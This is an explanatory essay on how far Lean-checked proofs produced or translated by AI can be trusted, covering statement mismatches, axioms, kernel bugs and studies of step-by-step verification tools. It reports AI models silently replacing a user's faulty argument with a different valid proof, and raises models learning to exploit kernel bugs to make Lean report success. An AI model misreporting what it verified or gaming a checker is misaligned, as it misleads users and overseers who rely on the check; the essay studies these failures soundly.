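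This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. Subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. This means p = q = 3 satisfies a condition like p + q − n = 0 for every n from 6 up, even though 3 + 3 equals n only when n is 6.

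All six kernels that Karazoupis tried accepted the proof. Evaluating it at n = 20 exposed the trick, because it returned 3 and 3, which do not add up to 20. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, the same pair added up to the number tested only once.

Real mismatches are usually less deceptive. According to Buzzard, about 290 theorems in OpenAI's release came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a real but smaller achievement. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the translations were finished. A reader would be mistaken to assume that a paper with Lean code has a Lean proof of its main theorem.

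For most of the other theorems, people could compare the two statements but had not yet done so systematically when Buzzard wrote. He had no reason to expect failures.

The difficulty of checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem depends very little on the length of the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but a correct statement of the theorem fits on one line. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to state. Axiom Math's version relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

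Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof would not rule out that error.

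### How often the meaning changes

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of an AI system's translations from graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way, which the paper calls *drift*. It does not name the system, so the rate is hard to compare with that of current models. The paper also has small inconsistencies, such as a benchmark of 2,183 pairs whose table adds up to 2,132. I'd treat 19% as a rough figure for one system rather than a rate for AI in general.

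Their example of drift is easy to overlook. The original theorem is that a suitable function reaches a highest value, which means *some point is at least as high as every point*. Swapping two phrases gives *for every point, some point is at least as high*, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. Lean will accept a proof of either statement.

Mohammad and Sheikh compared ways of detecting drift in deliberately altered statements, at a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Flagging statements that Lean could not quickly prove caught 41% of the altered ones, and an AI judge caught 63%. Their own method, which tests what a statement implies and what implies it, caught 90%.

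That method counts two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove each from the other. But any two statements that Lean can prove outright pass this test, so in theory the original theorem and the empty one would count as equivalent once Lean can prove both. The method can distinguish them only because it limits each proof search to 30 seconds, and a stronger search could make the method worse.

In large projects, the formal statements can differ badly from the mathematics they are meant to express. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and Hales lists the project among the year's milestones. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) quote a much more critical discussion among Lean users. Jack McCarthy looked at one book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements,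 and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent thought that the algebraic geometry results the system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are individual readers' comments and not a full audit, but Meta had relied mainly on other AIs to check that the Lean statements meant the same as the originals.

### Does the code run, and what does it assume?

For a short file, a user can answer Buzzard's second question by pasting the code into a free online Lean page and looking for errors. Large proofs need powerful hardware. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete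 his files.

A proof can fail to compile for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an AI-written website's check of its own 26 Lean files against the four questions. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release because Lean itself had changed. Both compiled again after repairs that altered no statement.

The third question matters because a file can compile while assuming what it is supposed to prove:

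```lean
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

Lean accepts this, since an axiom is an assumption and the theorem does follow from it. The command `#print axioms surprise` lists `shortcut` among the axioms used. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A user can check the list against these names without understanding them, and any other name is a reason to ask questions. If a proof relies on `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`.

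A subtler way to cheat is to redefine a word in the code, so that "prime" means "odd", for example. To catch this, Lean has a tool called comparator that checks a finished proof against a statement kept in a separate file. Someone still has to write or check that statement.

The 26 files used no `sorry` and no custom axioms, and six kernels accepted all of them after the two repairs. But thirteen statements on the website were stronger than what the files prove. AI agents found these by reading the pages next to the code, and they listed twenty more possible mismatches to check later. In most of those, the file proves an exact result about its own definition, while the page states the result for the thing the definition is meant to represent. The agents may have miscounted, but running more kernels would not have found any of the mismatches.

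### When the explanation uses a different proof

Even when the statement is correct and the proof is sound, the explanation's argument remains unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-6 Astra. They gave it the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a bad argument for it. The argument was that the expression factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and neither factor is negative. They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles.

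The model returned a correct proof using the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who learned only that Lean had accepted "the proof" could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

A numerical check of the factorization exposes the error straight away:

| x | x³ − x² − x + 1 | (x − 1)(x + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

The two sides agree only at −1 and 1. The explanation mentions these values as roots, so a user might well try them first and miss the error. The user has to test the step rather than the final claim, which is true and passes at every value.

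Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. A model that has to produce working Lean code revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it. Correct arguments can change too. In a second example, the model received a valid proof about matrices that began with a change of coordinates, and its Lean version omitted that step and used a shorter argument.

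The same authors found mismatches between the Lean code and OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The code confirms the paper's theorem that a smooth flow driven by an outside force can break down in finite time, but some intermediate steps differ. One step in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker.

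The paper's step still looks right to me. With four extra derivatives, the proof sums terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid, and that sum is finite because the exponent is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a looser estimate. In another step, the Lean proof differs from the paper in both the bound and the method. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not verify the paper's version of either step, not that either is wrong.

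They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in these two steps, and it described each one after about three minutes. A user who can't read Lean could ask a model to do the same. But they had told GPT-6 Astra that they were already concerned about a mistranslation, and a model given such a hint may also report differences that don't matter.

Some authors state exactly what they checked. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), whose proofs AI agents found and wrote up, says that its Lean code covers every numbered definition, statement and proof step of its own development, apart from listed exceptions. It also points to a record of where the text and the code differ in form. The human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. This is a far stronger claim than "checked in Lean", and readers can see its limits.

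### Can any AI translate everything faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI can. A simplified version of their example defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and r as 1/(n + 1). The claim is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is fine, but r doesn't exist. Every n has the solution x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. A translator might use a Lean function that returns the smallest member of a set and gives 0 if the set is empty. Then n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the claim, which had no meaning until it was translated.

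With more complicated equations in place of x + y = n, it can be extremely hard to tell whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a magic box that could. For any single n, we could write a program that searches for a solution and stops if it finds one, then use the box to check whether it stops. But if every n has a solution, we would go on checking n = 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, without learning that no suitable n exists. Bastounis and colleagues use known results about such equations to show that no cleverer method works for all of them, and that other ambiguities are harder still.

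I think the theorem matters less in practice than it may seem. It rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but a translator could still require a proof that n exists before translating. It would sometimes reject a meaningful text, but it would never make this mistake, and Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator must sometimes produce no translation. In ordinary mathematics, authors usually show that the things they define exist, and a user who saw this example could ask what n is. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often current models mistranslate, and it doesn't affect the kernel's check of a formal statement.

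### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted because it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix one hour after someone reported the bug on July 28.

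It was one of several such bugs that people found with AI help in 2026. The release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models. Those three require specially constructed input, so nobody is likely to trigger them by accident. They matter when code comes from a source that might be trying to get a false proof accepted, which could include a model that has learned to do whatever makes Lean report success.

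The usual defence is to run a second, separately written checker. In the Collatz case, the invalid proof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, which seems to weaken the case for this defence. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no independent checker that had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He prefers smaller kernels, which have less in them to go wrong.

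De Moura replies that fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs, and that the developers of nanoda had already fixed theirs. The proof passed only a week-old version of nanoda. The September bugs give his defence some further support, because a second checker would have helped with two of the three. Nanoda caught the attacks built on one, accepted a bad proof based on another, and was not exposed to the third, which affected only kernels built on Lean's own runtime. A second checker is therefore useful, but separately written programs do not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson found with their missile programs.

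By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one with a machine-checked proof that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. A translation of this kernel into another programming language guards against bugs in the software that runs the original. One command, `lake check --paranoid`, rechecks a project with all of the kernels.

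Kernel bugs are probably the least of the four worries for a user with an ordinary explanation. Few are known, and the developers fixed them quickly, while 13% of the OpenAI theorems with Lean code had mismatched statements.

### What is machine checking worth?

Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. The formal proof of the conjecture took about 20 years of human work, while AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Hales calls AI translation into Lean a practical reality. This is a large gain for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true.

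Buzzard also thinks that Lean code is an important signal if someone has answered the four questions. He and several other Lean experts support translating mathematics on a large scale but worry about the rush. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a badly run effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. To *know* a result, he has to study it until he has convinced himself. He borrows David Bessis's example that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Anyone who doubts this can convince themselves by trying and failing to picture a third crossing, an experience that a Lean certificate doesn't provide.

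I agree with him about knowledge, but a non-expert who cannot judge a proof already relies on authority, whether a textbook, a teacher or a chatbot. Lean is a better authority than a fluent explanation, because other people can rerun the check and other programs can repeat it. But it doesn't give the user understanding, which may be what they wanted when they asked for an explanation.

The harshest critics are DeMillo and Lipton, the computer scientists who published an early version of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma for software testers. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's release in *The Industrialization of Noise*, calling the release industrial pollution and raising three objections.

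One problem is that nobody has checked the definitions. Euler's formula says that the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and mathematicians argued for about a century before settling which solids the formula covers. A formal proof can easily use a definition that nobody has argued over. Buzzard makes much the same point in his first question, and the OpenAI cases show that the problem is real. He treats checking the definitions as a test that someone should carry out, while they expect the checking never to end for the most interesting theorems.

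They also object that each checker needs another checker, and point to the kernel bugs and to papers that OpenAI withdrew. The bugs are fair evidence, but the withdrawals aren't, because according to Buzzard the three papers had no Lean code. The withdrawals are also weak evidence in Lean's favor, since more than half of all the papers in the group had no Lean code and the three withdrawn ones shared a sign error. Some trust always remains, but the amount matters, and a false proof is much less likely to pass six current kernels than to get past a single tired reader.

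DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is that even a flawless proof is useless if nobody can read it, because it transmits only a single bit, verified or not verified. That bit is useful to a borrower who needs to know whether a payment formula is right, but much less useful to a student who wants to use the idea again. They suggest that AI companies pick one theorem and send someone to present it at a mathematics meeting and take questions. Someone who can answer questions about the argument would provide something the kernel doesn't.

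### For a user who reads no Lean

Such a user can answer some of Buzzard's questions and not others:

| Question | What the user can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Ask for it in plain English and test it on known cases | Subtle differences, long definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Run it, if the file is short | Large proofs need someone with a powerful machine |
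| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Look for `sorry` and unfamiliar axioms | Redefined words |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Ask for a recheck with several current kernels | Bugs that they share |

If the answers are good, the user can be very confident that the formal statement is true. But they would still have to check that the loan contract defines the interest rate the same way the statement does.

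A Lean proof that fails to compile is weaker evidence of a mistake than a failed numerical check, because the proof may only be unfinished or written for an older version of Lean than the user has. The failure alone isn't enough reason to reject the explanation.

Users also should not accept the explanation's steps just because Lean accepted the theorem. They can ask the model to write each step as a separate Lean statement, without correcting anything, and to report any that it cannot prove. The model may still correct a step without saying so, as it did with the factorization, so users can also check the steps without Lean by substituting a few numbers into them as they appear in the explanation. At x = 0, one side of the explanation's factorization is 1 and the other is −1, so the factorization is wrong.

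## Students using a proof assistant through ordinary language

Someone who can't read Lean can still have each step of an argument checked if software translates the steps into Lean and the results back into English. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, which they built at the University of California, Berkeley. Undergraduates wrote proofs in ordinary language, and LeanSide showed them how it had interpreted each step and whether Lean accepted it.

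### One proof through the system

One student had to express the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries in terms of its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions. The standard method splits the matrix into three factors. The middle one, S, has m rows and n columns and holds the singular values. The student wrote S² instead of SᵀS, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. This is a mistake because only a square matrix can be multiplied by itself.

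LeanSide processes a proof in four stages, using AI models throughout:

1. It reads the typed text or a photo of handwriting, works out what words like "hence" refer to, and splits the proof into small units. Each unit is either an assertion, which needs a proof, or a declaration, such as the introduction of a variable.
2. It writes each assertion as a Lean statement and leaves the proof blank.
3. It tries to prove each statement, using Lean's error messages to try again. If every statement has a proof, it tries to combine them into a proof of the whole problem.
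4. It translates each Lean statement and any error message back into English and displays them beside the student's own step.

Next to the faulty step, the student saw a message that S² is undefined because S is an m × n matrix and only square matrices can be raised to a power. The student corrected the step. The researchers' expert evaluators had overlooked this mistake. Numerical checks could also have missed it, because the final answer was right and S² equals SᵀS here when S is square.

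### Why the translation has to keep mistakes

If LeanSide had changed S² to SᵀS without telling the student, Lean would have accepted the corrected step, and the student would have seen a green mark beside the incorrect one. GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of correction when it replaced a wrong factorization with a correct proof.

*FaithformBench* measured how often AI translators turn false mathematical steps into provable statements. It took 12,784 correct steps from AI solutions, used a model to make a false version of each, and gave both versions to eight translators. All four specialised translators often made this error, and the ones that handled correct steps best were the most likely to make it. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made it less often.

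A repair can be very hard to see. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45, so a claim that it is 51 is false. But if the translation restricts x to whole numbers, the claim becomes provable, because no whole number satisfies the assumption 3ˣ = 5. One of the specialised translators made this kind of change.

LeanSide has two defences against silently repairing a student's mistakes. It writes all the statements before trying to prove any of them, and the model that translates them back into English never sees the student's text, so it can't hide a change by copying the student's wording. Some repairs still got through, because Lean rejects a statement whose matrix sizes don't fit together, and LeanSide revises the statement until Lean accepts it. In 12 cases, this removed small errors such as a missing transpose (the ᵀ in SᵀS), although the model had instructions to preserve mistakes. The same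 kind of error can therefore lead to either a helpful message or a silent repair.

### How accurate it was

Guo and colleagues released 14 problems to a linear algebra class over 13 weeks and analysed two-hour sessions with 23 of the students. None could write a Lean proof. They could use their notes and search the web but not ask a chatbot. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether LeanSide helped more than a chatbot or a textbook would have.

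The students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged that 56 were correct, 57 contained a wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false-alarm rate of 27%. Guo and colleagues report that LeanSide very rarely passed a wrong or incomplete proof.

The results for single steps show where the errors came from:

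| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translation changed the meaning | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |
| Faithful translation, wrong verdict | 40 of 1,020 (4%) | 1 of 95 (1%) |

When the translation was faithful, LeanSide missed only one wrong step. It had misclassified that step as a repetition of a known fact, so Lean never checked it. The bigger weakness was the translation, which changed the meaning of wrong steps about ten times as often as correct ones. If all 22 mistranslated wrong steps had passed, LeanSide would have missed about 20% of the wrong steps.

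The false alarms had other causes. LeanSide used fast, relatively weak models and a library of prepared results for the expected solutions, so a valid but unusual approach could fail. Students also left out details such as the size of a matrix, and LeanSide might then treat the matrix as an ordinary number. *LeanTutor* (2025), an earlier project from the same group, has the same difficulty because when Lean rejects a step, either the step or its translation may be wrong. Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce the false alarms.

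*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports an audit of 50 steps that had passed a different automated logic checker, Z3. The translation was faithful for 46, and only one of the other four could have given a misleading pass. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

### What helped students and what left them stuck

Of the 87 revisions students made after seeing feedback, 52 led to progress and 25 left them stuck or took them in a wrong direction. In most of the others, the student suspected that LeanSide was wrong and resubmitted the same proof or added detail.

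Clear error messages were the most common source of progress, but only 61 of 97 messages about single steps explained the mistake as a person would. Lean often reported a technical detail far below the level at which the student was thinking. Hints about what to prove next were clearer (11 of 13 were understandable) because they came from prepared results matched to the course's marking scheme. A chatbot user with a new question would not have such prepared results.

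One student had treated a matrix as a single number. LeanSide reported that the student's expression for the size of a matrix was undefined. The student searched the web, saw an AI summary that began "Yes, you can", and stopped reading. LeanSide then reported that a matrix and a single number cannot be equal, and the student went back to the summary. The rest of it included the qualification that only particular definitions of size apply, so LeanSide was correct.

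The unintended repairs also helped in 11 revisions, where students discovered a mistake because the English version of a step differed from what they had written. Their judgments of whether a translation was faithful matched the experts' for 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. But students looked mostly at the steps with error messages. In three cases they missed a changed claim, usually because it had a green mark, and wasted the next revision. LeanSide makes students click "this is what I meant" for each step before handing in a proof, but most left this until the end.

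A green mark also doesn't show why a step is true. One student read the comments in the Lean code and found that a verified step held only because both sides were zero. Another learned that the prover had used the final conclusion to justify a step leading to it. Twenty of the 23 students found no extra information they needed in the code, but they found it useful to know that it existed. One of them trusted the system more because the code was there, which could be a problem if the code had proved a different statement. Students who doubted a proof became more confident as they compared each translated step with what they had meant, not as soon as LeanSide verified it.

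### Following Euclid sentence by sentence

In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. Their system, Pistis, produces Lean proofs that follow a written proof sentence by sentence. They applied it to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*.

One proposition is that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then the sides AB and AC are equal. Euclid supposes that AB is longer and marks a point D on it so that DB equals AC. Two sides of triangle DBC and the angle between them then match those of triangle ACB, so the triangles must be equal. But DBC is only part of ACB, so they can't be equal. Lean accepts this proof as well as a much shorter one that flips the triangle over and lays it on itself.

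Pistis splits the written proof into pieces, turns each piece into a Lean statement, and only then tries to prove the statements in order. Mao and colleagues require five things of the result:

| Requirement | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The pieces, joined in order, give the whole written proof | A script |
| Each piece makes one assertion | A human expert |
| The Lean version keeps the meaning of each assertion and its assumptions | A human expert |
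| The Lean steps come in the written order | A script |
| The Lean proof uses each cited proposition before the step that relies on it | A script |

Even a proof that meets all five may not be completely faithful, because Lean needs details that Euclid left out. For example, Euclid considers only the case where AB is longer, so Pistis has to prove that the same argument works when AC is longer.

To measure faithfulness, Mao and colleagues had 14 people who knew Lean compare the new proofs with those in an earlier Lean version of Euclid, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how well a proof followed the textbook's reasoning, the new proofs averaged 4.52 and the earlier ones 3.68.

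The work also exposed 52 gaps and mistakes in the text. In 33 places, a sentence relied on an assumption that automated tools could not confirm from what came before. Two were wrong citations in the English edition, one of which cites a proposition about halving angles to justify halving a line. The other 17 were gaps in the reasoning. For example, Euclid states that when two lines across a circle intersect, the product of the two parts of one equals the product of the two parts of the other. He covers the cases where both lines or neither passes through the centre, but not where only one does. The proposition is true in that case too, so no numerical test of it would reveal the gap.

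When Pistis can't prove a step, it can try to prove that the step is false. It did this with an AI-written proof about isosceles triangles. The proof included the claim that if side AB is extended past B to D, angle CBD is a right angle. A reader could refute this by drawing an equilateral triangle, where the angle is 120 degrees.

### When the AI wrote the argument

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, designed for AI-written proofs, for checking an argument step by step without its author present. The method splits a proof into small steps to make it harder for the prover to bypass a faulty one. A Lean result counts only if an AI judge finds that the Lean statement matches the original step. On 350 olympiad problems, the method correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, 81% of the time, compared with 72% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly.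 The improvement is useful, but the method still got nearly one proof in five wrong.

AI explanations may also be easier to translate than the students' proofs, which were often vague or unfinished. But false alarms would be a bigger problem. In the LeanSide study, 59% of the proofs were wrong or incomplete, whereas a model might give only 20 wrong explanations in 1,000. At LeanSide's false-alarm rate, checking those 1,000 explanations would produce about 260 false alarms and at most 20 correct warnings.

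The students recognised nearly all the false alarms, agreeing with the experts on 99% of the inaccurate feedback. They relied mostly on their own knowledge of mathematics. One explained that "it's much easier to decide if one step is correct" than to judge a whole proof, but a user who can't judge an explanation may not be able to judge its individual steps either.

The students also knew what they had meant, whereas a person reading an AI's explanation can only compare two texts. That reader might notice that 51 had become 45 but could easily overlook the added condition that x is a whole number. Even faithful translations rarely matched the students' own wording, so a difference in wording is weak evidence of a changed meaning.

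Unlike a student, who needs a verdict on their own argument, a reader of an AI explanation may be satisfied with any correct argument. That reader could ignore the original explanation and read the English version of the steps Lean accepted, so a silent repair would do no harm. In the LeanSide study, the translation back into English was wrong in only four of the steps whose meaning changed. The reader would still have to check that the problem and its assumptions were the intended ones.
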